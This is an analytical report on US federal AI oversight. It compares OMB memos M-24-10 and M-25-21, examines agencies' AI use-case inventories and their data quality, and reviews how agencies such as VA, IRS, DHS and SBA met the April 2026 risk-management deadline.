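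M-25-21 merged the categories and kept two of the six extra practices, appeals and public feedback. Both now apply to all high-impact AI, so on paper the merger added duties for systems that affect only safety. It removed several for systems that affect people's rights.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption covers listed uses where AI | controls or significantly influences the outcome | is a principal basis for the decision |
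| Who can lift the label | Only the chief AI officer, after a risk assessment | An appropriate official, in writing to the chief AI officer |
| Testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review of a system in use | At least yearly | Periodic |
| Tests for unequal performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
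| Notice to people affected | Required | Not required |
| Choice of a human instead of AI | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Not required |
| General exemption for pilots | No | Yes |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

The change in the presumption may matter as much as the missing practices. M-24-10 would have presumed that the label applied to the benefits tool if the tool significantly influenced which claims the agency refused, as it almost certainly would. M-25-21 presumes that a listed use is high-impact only where AI is a principal basis for the decision, which is the same question the agency has to answer to determine whether the use is high-impact.

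The loss of the discrimination test would also affect the tool. Suppose 900 of the 9,000 eligible claimants are over 65, and the tool wrongly flags 90 of them and 90 of everyone else. The overall error rate is still 2%, but it is 10% for the older group and about 1% for the rest. M-24-10 required agencies to look for such a gap, reduce it if it led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the tool for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Under M-25-21, the impact assessment must still cover civil rights, and monitoring must look for violations of the law, but an agency could meet both requirements without comparing error rates by age.

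M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and claimants have also lost that right. A claimant can still appeal, but she is unlikely to ask whether the software was wrong if she doesn't know it flagged her claim. The opt-out was a weaker protection because it did not apply to AI used solely to detect fraud, and a chief AI officer could waive it if it would cause the agency undue hardship.

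The two grounds for a waiver are word for word the same in M-25-21 as in the earlier memo, although Langevin describes the newer standard as broader and more permissive. Her point about tone is fairer, because the newer memo urges agencies to move fast.

The older safeguards had little time to work. Agencies had to comply with them or stop using the AI by December 1, 2024, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year. OMB replaced the memo four months after that deadline.

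### How one agency narrowed the rule for hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the civil service, has shown how much depends on the words "principal basis". On August 27, its director, Scott Kupor, sent department heads *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo that interprets M-25-21 but does not amend it. OPM consulted OMB, but the views are OPM's own, and agencies still make their own determinations.

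M-25-21 presumes that AI used for hiring decisions and pre-employment screening is high-impact. OPM reviewed seven common uses of AI in hiring, from drafting job announcements to screening résumés and scoring candidates, and concluded that none is typically a principal basis for a decision if agencies meet certain conditions. OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official, not the AI, justifies the decision.

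When AI summarizes an applicant's documents, the official must be able to reach the same result from the documents themselves. Agencies must check samples of the AI's output for accuracy, paying particular attention to findings that would remove an applicant from consideration. If officials simply approve what the AI produces, OPM wants the use treated as high-impact, even if a person signs every decision.

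OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies that had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that clear instructions were generally a positive step, but he worried that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job and still not be covered by the safeguards. He called the treatment of applicant evaluation the memo's "most striking example".

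A footnote by OMB supports OPM's reading. But the label now depends on how carefully officials review the AI's work, and the agency itself judges that. An agency that met all of OPM's conditions would already be doing much of the testing and oversight that M-25-21 requires. However, it would skip the impact assessment and the independent reviewer, who might notice if the agency stopped meeting those conditions. OPM also has an interest in the outcome because it is adding AI features to the hiring tools it runs for other agencies.

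The benefits agency could apply the same reasoning to its tool. If reading a flagged claim properly takes 45 minutes, 1,000 flagged claims a month need 750 hours, or about five full-time examiners. Two examiners could give each claim only 18 minutes. They would probably rely on the tool's summary, which would make the use high-impact under OPM's test without any change to the software. Staff shortages make this a realistic worry. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

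### Who can make an agency comply

M-25-21 imposes no fines, and no outside body has to approve a system before an agency uses it. An agency that ignores the memo risks questions from OMB, a critical audit, pressure from Congress, and bad publicity.

OMB has the most direct power. Agencies must be ready to show OMB how they carried out the practices, in periodic reviews, in the yearly inventory or on request. OMB also prepares the president's budget, which gives agencies a reason to cooperate.

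OMB collects less information about the uses that agencies have exempted. In the 2025 inventory, it asked agencies nine risk-management questions, most of them multiple choice, on matters such as testing, monitoring and appeals. It asked them only about deployed uses that the agency itself had called high-impact.

M-25-21 is also inconsistent about how agencies report "not high-impact" findings to OMB. The main text requires agencies to provide them on request, but the table of deadlines at the end, included in the copy posted by the ACLU (2025), requires agencies to report them directly to OMB at least once a year. The main text also requires agencies to publish a summary of each finding. OMB promised detailed instructions there, but its reporting guidance for 2025 has instructions for publishing waivers and none for these findings.

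Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can examine more closely how an agency has labeled its AI. The inspector general at the Small Business Administration (SBA) concluded that a pilot using AI to detect fraud in pandemic loans met OMB's definition of high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot wasn't in the agency's inventory, and SBA had not convened its AI governance board.

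SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve its process for identifying high-impact uses of AI. It did so after GAO criticized its AI reporting in May 2026 and a House committee advanced a bill to require an annual report on its AI. The agency has so far only promised changes, and the inspector general will not close the recommendations until it sees evidence of them.

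An audit can also reveal AI uses that no one has assessed. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) covers a September 2026 report that found the Internal Revenue Service was using AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. M-24-10 had presumed that AI used to decide which taxpayers to audit was rights-impacting. That use is no longer on the list of presumed cases, though the general definition may still cover it.

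### Who can make OMB comply

OMB has also missed deadlines, and agencies have no power over it. GAO recommended that OMB issue the guidance Congress had asked for in 2020, which was already overdue. OMB agreed with one of GAO's recommendations to it and disputed another, saying it had recently taken action.

OMB finally issued the guidance five months after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which also called for it. The timing suggests that the president's instruction moved OMB to act when a statute and an audit had not. The president is best placed to enforce OMB's deadlines because he can give it orders and replace its director, but he is unlikely to enforce deadlines for rules that his own administration considers too burdensome.

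Congress can hold hearings, demand documents or attach conditions to OMB's funding. Courts can sometimes order an agency to do what a statute requires, but somebody would have to sue and show that the missing guidance had harmed them, which would be hard because the guidance is addressed to agencies. Where OMB has made a commitment only in its own memo, as with the instructions for publishing "not high-impact" findings, it can change the memo.

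GAO (2026) compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in the use of AI, and found that the guidance did not fully address eight of them as of January 2026. It suggested that OMB could use the Chief AI Officers Council to share ways of handling them, but OMB can decline the suggestion.

### Are detailed rules worth their cost?

The administration argues that detailed rules delay useful tools. The White House wants accountability for AI to follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. Under M-24-10, the benefits agency would have had to document 15 practices, and every month of delay would have slowed decisions for people who needed the money. A small team might also have satisfied the rules by filling in forms, which would have protected no one. Langevin cites earlier research in which fewer than 40% of the actions required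 under key federal AI rules could be verified as done, so a longer list of duties doesn't guarantee more safety.

The evidence that the safeguards cause delay is thin, however. OPM's memo argues that agencies "may be compromising" efficiency and quality by failing to adopt AI in hiring, but it doesn't count the tools that agencies delayed or dropped because of the safeguards. OPM and Anex-Ries also both point out that the high-impact label doesn't ban anything.

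Supporters of detailed rules argue that agencies left to themselves will do least where the risk is greatest. Langevin expects people who rely on a small or poorly funded agency to get weaker safeguards. The SBA pilot and the unassessed uses at the Internal Revenue Service fit this concern. But both happened while binding rules were in force, so they are better evidence for closer checking than for longer rules.

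On balance, the argument for M-25-21's shorter list is reasonable, but the argument for letting agencies decide privately whether a use is high-impact is much weaker. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact already has to write down the reason. Publishing that document would cost the benefits agency almost nothing, would not delay its tool, and would let claimants, auditors and other agencies judge the reason.

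## AI use-case inventories as a test of compliance

Federal agencies are legally required to publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. The inventory is also the main way for outsiders to check whether agencies have met their other duties, because agencies report there whether they have tested a system, assessed its impact or set up appeals. If an agency decides that a listed use is not high-impact, the inventory is the public's best chance of reading the reason. If a benefits agency left its claims tool off the list, it would break the inventory rule and make it very hard for anyone to find out whether it had followed the others.

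### How an entry gets onto the list

Each inventory entry starts in the office that uses the AI. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whoever is responsible for an AI use must submit an entry as soon as managers approve resources for it, according to GAO's March 2026 audit of the agency. A small governance team sends agency-wide requests as OMB's deadline approaches and helps staff with the form. The Treasury Department then publishes the IRS entries as part of its own inventory.

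Departments had to send their 2025 inventories to OMB by December 22, 2025, and post public versions by January 28, 2026. A 43-day government shutdown had delayed the schedule, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. OMB merged the public versions into one file, which it last updated on April 14, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

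The instructions cover AI that an agency is developing, piloting or using, or has retired since the last inventory, whether it built the system or bought it. OMB tells staff who are unsure about a use to include it. An agency with no AI must post a notice saying so, which lets readers distinguish it from an agency that hasn't reported.

The inventories exclude the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. Agencies can also leave out AI they use for basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to produce a tool for the agency or the AI already influences decisions about individuals. They report 20 common commercial uses, such as drafting documents and generating code, only once for the whole agency, unless a use is high-impact. They can withhold information from the public version where the law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment or to conceal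 inefficiency or illegality.

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) also required metrics on AI that agencies did not have to list individually. FedScoop could not determine when the public would see those metrics, and the 2025 instructions no longer require them.

The label that an agency gives a use then determines what else it must disclose.

| How the agency classifies the use | Extra information required in 2025 |
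|---|---|
| High-impact and deployed | Answers to the nine risk-management questions, including one on operator training |
| High-impact, but in development or a pilot | None |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | A written justification |
| Not high-impact | None |

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the public file has a column for the justification, although the list of fields in OMB's instructions does not mention it. The paper, by a team from Cornell and the University of Toronto, studies three years of inventories.

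This design gives agencies another reason to choose a low label. If the benefits agency has not trained its examiners, it can avoid reporting that publicly by labeling its tool "not high-impact."

### Missing lists and faulty lists

In 2020, before any rule required a count, outside researchers David Engstrom, Daniel Ho and two co-authors made the first broad one, finding 157 uses of AI at 64 of 142 federal agencies. In December of that year, Executive Order 13960 told agencies to count their own uses.

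Das and colleagues report that *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a 2023 Stanford study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Ho, found that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published the required inventory. The low share of verifiable actions that Langevin cites probably comes from the same study. At the time, outsiders could not tell whether an agency with no published inventory had no AI, had failed to make a list, or had made one without publishing it. OMB now requires agencies without AI to give notice, which removes some of that doubt.

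In December 2023 GAO examined the existing inventories. It reviewed the 24 large agencies except Defense. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal 2022, and three reported none. Only about 200 uses were in operation.

Five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some did not give a use case's stage, so readers could not tell whether a tool was running or only an idea. Two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

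GAO made 35 recommendations, 15 of which were for an agency to correct its inventory. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the 35. Those four concerned a public roadmap from OMB, programs that rotate staff between agencies, and a plan from the Department of Transportation, so GAO had not closed any of the 15 inventory recommendations.

An agency may have acted on a recommendation that GAO still lists as open. Homeland Security, for example, sent GAO its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO found that gaps remained. Agencies then filed new inventories in late 2024 on a much longer form, so the lists GAO had criticized were out of date before the agencies had satisfied the auditors. Still, four years after the executive order, GAO could not confirm that any of those 15 agencies had fixed its list.

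### How an agency loses track of its own AI

The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order, although it had several uses of AI in various stages to report before 2025. Its officials told GAO that they could not determine why the earlier inventories had not appeared, and pointed to staff turnover and a lack of documentation. The explanation is plausible but cannot be checked, because the records that would support it are missing. GAO recommended written procedures identifying who is responsible for the inventory, and the agency agreed.

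The IRS had a governance team, a policy and a form, but still had problems with its AI inventory. In June 2025 its internal inventory listed 126 active uses, up from the 10 it had reported in August 2022. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic status information, such as whether the AI was in development or in operation.

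Staff cuts were partly responsible. In early 2025 the IRS suspended its quality reviews, which required long conversations with the people who ran each system. By May the governance team was accepting entries that gave only a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials argued that a partial entry was better than none. That is a reasonable choice for a short-staffed office, but such entries contain no information about safeguards.

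Some entries combined several uses of the same tool. The IRS built one tool to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units now use it to choose taxpayers for audits aimed at noncompliance, and a single entry covered all three uses. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. IRS officials disagreed, saying that the uses had a similar goal. If GAO is right, an agency could label a tool according to its lowest-risk use and never assess the others.

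Other systems were missing altogether. The IRS pays the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, and the officials responsible said they had not known the service used AI. The IRS's criminal investigators also left out several AI tools that gather online information to build cases. They said that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that listing the tools might reveal too much to people outside law enforcement.

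These omissions matter more than the blank fields because mistakes in identity checks and criminal cases can do serious harm. They also show that an honest agency can produce an incomplete list. As of May 2025 the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for AI, and a procurement official said that thousands of contract documents remained unexamined. The agency agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify existing contracts that involve AI.

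### How much of the growth is real

The number of entries has risen with each government-wide release.

| Release | Entries | Agencies | Entries in the riskiest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | Not stated | OMB did not ask |
| 2024, as of December 17, 2024 | 1,757 | 37 | 227 |
| 2024, as of January 23, 2025 | 2,133 | 41 | 351 |
| 2025, as of April 2026 | 3,611 | 56 | 445 |

The two totals for 2024 come from the same web page. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 entries in December, the day after submissions were due, with a note that updates would follow. By late January OMB had added 376 entries: 240 from the Justice Department, 66 from Transportation, 54 from Education and 16 from the National Credit Union Administration. All 124 of the added entries in the riskiest category, rights- or safety-impacting AI, came from Justice. The December figures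 therefore omitted about a third of the government's AI in that category.

Government Executive compared the 2025 total with the December figure and reported a rise of 105%. FedScoop used the January figure, which gives a rise of 69%. The smaller number is better because a rise of 105% would be correct only if all 314 uses that Justice reported in 2025 were new, and the department had reported 240 a year earlier.

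Even 69% overstates the growth in use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, accounting for 407 of the 1,478 additional entries. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much, but that it had started to include research projects it had previously left out. GAO had named NASA as one of the two agencies with the most AI in fiscal 2022, so NASA's total seems to have fallen steeply and then recovered largely because the agency changed its view of what it had to count.

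Without NASA, the rise is 51%. The Department of Energy's entries also rose, from 79 to 340. The department gave no public reason for this, though it had attributed an earlier increase, in 2023, to a clearer definition of research and development. Without either agency, the rise is 40%, which probably better represents the rest of the government. Even that figure reflects better reporting by other agencies and the participation of more agencies, as well as new use.

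Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the data, told FedScoop that the increase reflected new uses, better reporting and NASA. GAO's audit makes it possible to separate new uses from better reporting at one agency, the IRS. Of the 126 uses active there in June 2025, 84, or two-thirds, had begun in the previous three years. But 43 uses had begun before the first public inventory in August 2022 and did not enter the internal list until 2023 or later. A tool for spotting possible insider threats took more than two and a half years to appear on the list.

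The rise between 2023 and 2024 has the same problem. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, wrote in *AI in Action* (2025) that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use in the last year." GAO found that entries from the same 11 agencies rose 94% over that period, from 571 to 1,110. The government-wide total tripled, from 710 to a final 2,133. Much of the difference between the two increases comes from agencies joining the inventory or reporting more fully.

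Some rule changes reduce the number of use cases agencies list. In 2025 OMB moved common commercial uses into a separate file, where each agency answers once per task. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three-quarters of the large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Such a chatbot may appear as a few ticked boxes, while a model used by one small NASA research team counts as a full entry. HHS, the health department, warned readers of its 2024 inventory that use cases "come in various sizes". Definitions also change. IRS officials said agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

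The 2025 total of 3,611 entries also includes AI that nobody is using. About 9% of the entries describe retired systems, and most of the rest describe systems in development or pilots. Federal use of AI almost certainly grew in 2025, but part of the growth in entries is a sign that agencies are complying better with the inventory rule.

The same caution applies to the high-impact entries, because an agency with many of them could be taking the most risks or simply classifying its systems most carefully. Their number rose from 351 to 445, while their share of the inventory fell from 16% to 12%. VA reported 215 of them, nearly half. It runs hospitals, so it has many systems that affect patients, but it may also apply the label more readily than other departments. HHS, which had the longest inventory in 2025, reported very few.

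### Following the same system from year to year

Government-wide totals cannot show what happened to any one system, so Das and colleagues linked entries in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories that described the same use of AI. They compare the inventories to a palimpsest, a manuscript page scraped and written over, because each release replaces the last without explaining what changed.

Linking the 2024 and 2025 entries was hard because the public files lack stable identifiers. The 2024 file has no column for them, and 704 of the 2025 entries have no identifier. OMB instructs agencies not to reuse a retired system's identifier, but it lets them delete the identifier column from the public version.

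The researchers began with entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly or nearly so, which gave them 1,162 pairs between 2024 and 2025. For the remaining entries, they calculated a similarity score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

Each term on the right is a score for how closely the two entries' wording agrees. An algorithm then found the best set of one-to-one pairs, and the first author reviewed those that scored at least 0.48 and had similar enough titles or descriptions. For 2024 and 2025, he reviewed 186 pairs and accepted 170.

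Two pairs with similar scores show why a person had to review the matches. Homeland Security had a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" in 2024 and a "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" in 2025. Their titles scored 0.51 for similarity and their descriptions 0.18. If both entries named the same bureau, the total is 0.72 × 0.51 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.08 × 1, or about 0.48. The reviewer rejected that pair but accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which had a slightly higher total of 0.51 even though their descriptions had no similarity.

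This matching linked 1,332 uses across 2024 and 2025. Because 87% of the links rest on matching titles, errors of judgment in the rest are unlikely to change the main results. The bigger weakness is that the method could have missed entries that an office renamed and rewrote, so the 2,279 unmatched entries from 2025 may not all be new systems.

In 2024, agencies labeled 272 of the linked uses rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. In 2025, they labeled 228 of those high-impact. The other 44, about one in six, left the top category, so agencies no longer had to answer the nine questions about them. Agencies labeled 16 of the 44 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a justification. They labeled the remaining 28 "not high-impact", which does not, and gave no reason for 18 of them. Those 18 include all of VA's moves of this kind.

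Some of the 44 moves may have been correct, either because OMB had changed the categories or because an agency realized it had been too cautious in 2024. Agencies also raised 13 uses to high-impact that they had put in neither risk category the year before. Without stated reasons, outsiders cannot tell a corrected mistake from an evasion. The true number of uses that left the riskiest category is also uncertain, because the researchers could follow only 272 of the 351 uses in that category in the 2024 file.

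**Reasons that agencies gave.** The 2025 file has 110 entries under "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", and 109 of them include a justification. The Justice Department wrote 32 of these justifications, all with the same sentence, which paraphrases OMB's definition in the negative. One of the 32 was for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product. Justice classified it as rights-impacting in 2024 and as not high-impact in 2025, but described its outputs identically in both years.

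Das and colleagues count only 69 distinct texts among the 109 justifications and suggest that agencies may have assessed whole types of AI instead of individual uses. However, most of the repetition came from the Justice Department's 32 entries. The other 77 justifications contain about 68 different texts. Different wording does not make a justification good, and in several entries the Energy Department wrote only that it had not yet determined the impact.

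Two offices within the Justice Department also disagreed about PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact in 2025, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses, or about 41 of 227. Most of the uses with established training were at Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. Justice answered that training was in progress for all of its uses, and VA left the question blank for all of its own.

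The 18.1% is therefore a minimum. A VA clinician may have had excellent training that nobody recorded on the form. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA might still be taking the same care as before, but that the missing detail left her with "a lot less confidence". VA filled in most of its missing risk-management answers after the April 2026 deadline, so the blanks were partly due to late paperwork.

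The researchers also compared agencies' responses to four questions required for the same AI uses in both 2024 and 2025: how the agency obtained the system, what data went into it, whether it involved personal information, and whether it had a security authorization. Justice left most of these blank in 2024 and answered them in 2025, accounting for 89% of all new answers. VA did the reverse, accounting for 84% of the answers that disappeared.

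In 2024, for example, VA reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and social history, as well as their race, sex and age. In 2025 it left those questions blank. The file contains no sign that the system had changed. Two departments had changed how they filled in a form, but a reader who saw only the government-wide percentages might think that federal agencies had gradually become more open.

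The inventories provide the weakest evidence on safeguards. Only 26 linked uses had to report on an impact assessment in both years. Agencies answered the question for all 26 in 2024 but left it blank for nine of them in 2025. OMB had also cut the form from 62 fields to 36. It dropped the questions on whether AI could act without direct human involvement and whether agencies notified the people affected, and it added one on training. For most safeguards, the inventories therefore cannot show whether practice got better or worse after M-25-21 replaced the earlier memo.

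Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers, a log of changes to the questions, and a stated reason whenever a use enters or leaves a high-risk category. They also recommend that agencies distinguish late answers from those the rules no longer require. The identifiers would be the easiest of these to adopt because OMB already requires agencies to assign them.

### What a completed form leaves open

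An inventory records what agencies state about their AI. If the benefits agency reports that it tested its claims tool before deployment, the inventory shows only that it selected "yes" from a menu. The form has no place for the number of claims in the test, the error rate, or the share of eligible people whom the tool wrongly flagged. OMB checks submissions against its list of required fields, which can reveal missing answers but not false or generous ones.

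The free-text answers are not much more informative. In many entries, the Justice Department wrote that the person in charge "relied on DOJ AI governance practices to evaluate impacts and risks". For a résumé-screening tool, Homeland Security wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the impact assessment. These answers are adoption on paper, because they name a procedure without reporting anything staff learned by following it.

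A changed answer is just as hard to interpret. In 2024 Homeland Security named false positives and bias as risks of its Hurricane Score, which helps staff decide how strictly to supervise a person's case. It also said people had a way to contest the outcome. In 2025 it named only false positives and said the law ruled out an appeal. The department did not explain the changes. It may have corrected an error, changed the system or received new legal advice.

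The inventories also do not show whether a safeguard changed a decision. By 2025, agencies had retired 128 of the 543 linked uses that were in development in 2024. Some may have ended because testing exposed a serious flaw, as when VA dropped its SoKat tool after comparing it with existing ones. Others may have lost funding or staff. OMB does not ask why an agency retired a system, so a retirement prompted by risk management, the best available sign that the practice is working, looks the same in the inventories as a canceled contract. OMB also does not ask where staff learned a practice, so the inventories alone cannot separate the influence of the AI Community of Practice from that of a memo.

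Outsiders have started to look for independent evidence. Emma Lurie and colleagues compared the inventories with federal notices about databases of personal records and federal requests to collect information from the public. They too had trouble following a system from one record to another.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, used software that detects AI-generated text to analyze about 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. In the four American sources, the average share of text that the software flagged was near zero in 2021 and about 5% in 2026, with a margin of error of 1% to 11%. The highest score, 10%, was for an Army journal. The Department of Defense does not have to publish an inventory, so this method can find AI use where no inventory exists. But detectors make mistakes, and finding AI-assisted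 prose in a journal does not show whether anyone tested a system that affects people's rights.

Only someone with access to an agency's records can check the answers about safeguards. GAO used such access at the IRS to look for missing systems and incomplete fields. With little extra work, an auditor could also pick 20 high-impact entries for which an agency reported testing and ask for the test results.

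## What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies one year, until April 3, 2026, to apply the seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI. An agency that had neither documented the practices for a system nor obtained a waiver by then had to switch the system off. The deadline is the clearest test available of what a binding order achieves, because the order set a date, a list of duties and a consequence.

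Public postings don't reliably show what agencies did by the deadline. OMB required agencies to document the practices and be ready to show their records, which is a weaker requirement than publishing them. Its reporting instructions did tell agencies to update their inventories "as appropriate" to reflect compliance. An agency may still have done the work without posting anything, or posted a complete form and done little else.

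### Who answered and how

The best evidence comes from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies in April 2026, and the article describes 15 of them. Eleven of the 15 fit one or more of four kinds of response.

| Response by the time of the survey | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Said they had complied | Labor, Veterans Affairs (VA), NASA |
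| Withdrew uses or moved them back to an earlier stage | VA, State (Labor and NASA also said they had stopped or removed some) |
| Changed a label from high-impact to not high-impact | Energy, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Posted no update and did not reply | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services (HHS), Commerce, Transportation |

Of the other four, GSA said it had not needed to end any use, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) had reported no high-impact uses. SBA's report is weak evidence that it had none, because, according to FedScoop, its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them.

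### Claims set against entries

The Department of Labor made the firmest claim. A spokesperson said it had paused or discontinued any AI use that fell short of federal standards, but did not say which ones. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The previous inventory did not include risk levels, so nobody outside the department can tell what it stopped.

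NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but it reported in its updated inventory that it was still developing the monitoring and had not completed an independent review. OMB requires that review before an official accepts the risk, so the approval was incomplete. NASA may have been within the rules if the system was only a pilot, but if it was in full use, NASA should have switched it off or obtained a waiver.

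The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, but one of its high-impact uses changed from "pilot" to "retired" between its two 2026 inventories. The statement and the inventories are consistent if the pilot simply ended. State had applied some of the practices to its other two high-impact uses but reported no appeals process for either.

The EPA is the clearest case of a missed deadline. It had one high-impact AI use in operation that did not yet meet all the requirements, and there is no sign that the agency stopped it. The EPA told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its AI uses.

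The EPA also relabeled a records management system as not high-impact, and Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes look defensible, since an AI office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone, and the original labels may have been overcautious. The timing is less reassuring, because several agencies altered their inventories around the deadline, and FedScoop found that some of them removed the high-impact label that made the deadline apply.

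### Why VA looks worse in OMB's file than on its own website

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register that AI Analytics built from OMB's consolidated file, shows no answer on pre-deployment testing for 318 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, or 71%. VA had 215 of the 445, the most of any agency, and left the safeguard questions blank in OMB's file. But VA told FedScoop that it had complied, and it uploaded a new inventory with all nine safeguard questions answered for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams.

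Both accounts are accurate. OMB required those answers only for deployed high-impact uses. VA had about 94 of these before it retired four or moved them back to development, so it did not have to answer for the other 120 or so. Its required answers were late, and OMB never added them to its file, which it last updated on April 14. The gaps remained when AI Analytics rebuilt its register from that file on August 20.

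Across the government, Das and colleagues counted 227 deployed high-impact uses in the file, so agencies owed no answers on the remaining 218. At least 100 of the 318 blanks on testing were therefore overdue, and VA's upload probably filled most of them. Treating the 71% as a measure of neglect would overstate it badly. AI Analytics records a blank as "not stated" rather than "no".

FedScoop did not report how many of VA's answers were "yes" and how many were "in progress". VA had described its safeguards in some detail in 2024, so it probably did much of the work before the form existed.

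The four uses that VA moved back to pre-deployment or retired could be the best evidence that the deadline changed a decision. But VA could also have just changed the labels. An agency doesn't have to apply safeguards to a use it calls "pre-deployment", and FedScoop does not report whether clinicians stopped using the tools.

### The departments that posted nothing

The five silent departments had different amounts to report. AI Analytics counted 114 high-impact uses at Justice, 55 at Homeland Security and two at HHS, together 38% of the government's total. Commerce and Transportation had at most two between them, so they may have been silent only because they had nothing to add.

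HHS got its count down to two partly by downgrading several systems that it had earlier judged to have a significant effect on the public, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. In June 2026 the HHS inventory page still had a review date of January 29.

MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that, in the Justice Department's inventory before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. Other parts of the department reported similar delays and said that work on all the requirements was under way. It is unclear whether they have finished since then.

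Homeland Security has a real counterpart to the face-matching tool used as an example so far. Mobile Fortify is an app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with agency records, and agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used it since May 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in late January 2026, nine weeks before the deadline, ICE had not finished its impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. ICE also had not completed monitoring, and it had no fail-safe and no way for a person to contest a match. OMB's one-year grace period arguably allowed this until April 3. After that, ICE had to finish the work, obtain a waiver or stop using the app.

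### Homeland Security's answer in July

Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. By then it had generally filled in the safeguard questions for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which does not discuss Mobile Fortify separately. OMB's rule required the department to stop using any noncompliant tools by April, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened with the undocumented tools between then and July. The department did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

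DHS retired four uses, three of them high-impact: ICE's Hurricane Score, which had rated people's risk of absconding since February 2019; an ICE résumé-screening tool that had gone live only that January; and a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water. Safeguards could have prompted any of these retirements. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended, and the inventory doesn't record why it was retired. The résumé tool could also have a successor that faces fewer requirements under OPM's hiring memo of the following month.

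Other systems stayed in use or in testing with less information about them than before:

- **License plates.** ICE moved a tool that captures and analyzes license plates back to "pilot", though it had called the tool operational since September 2025. It deleted the safeguard answers, all of which had been "in progress". Agencies must let people opt out of an exempt pilot where possible, but a driver can hardly opt out of a plate reader.
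- **Traveler identity.** CBP lowered the label on a mobile identity tool for travelers, gave no reason, and erased answers it had already completed.
- **Translation.** ICE listed a real-time translation tool as deployed since June 2025. In January it had described the same tool, which staff use in immigration interviews, as not yet deployed. For a year, then, a high-impact system was in operation while the public record put it in the category that owes no safeguard answers.

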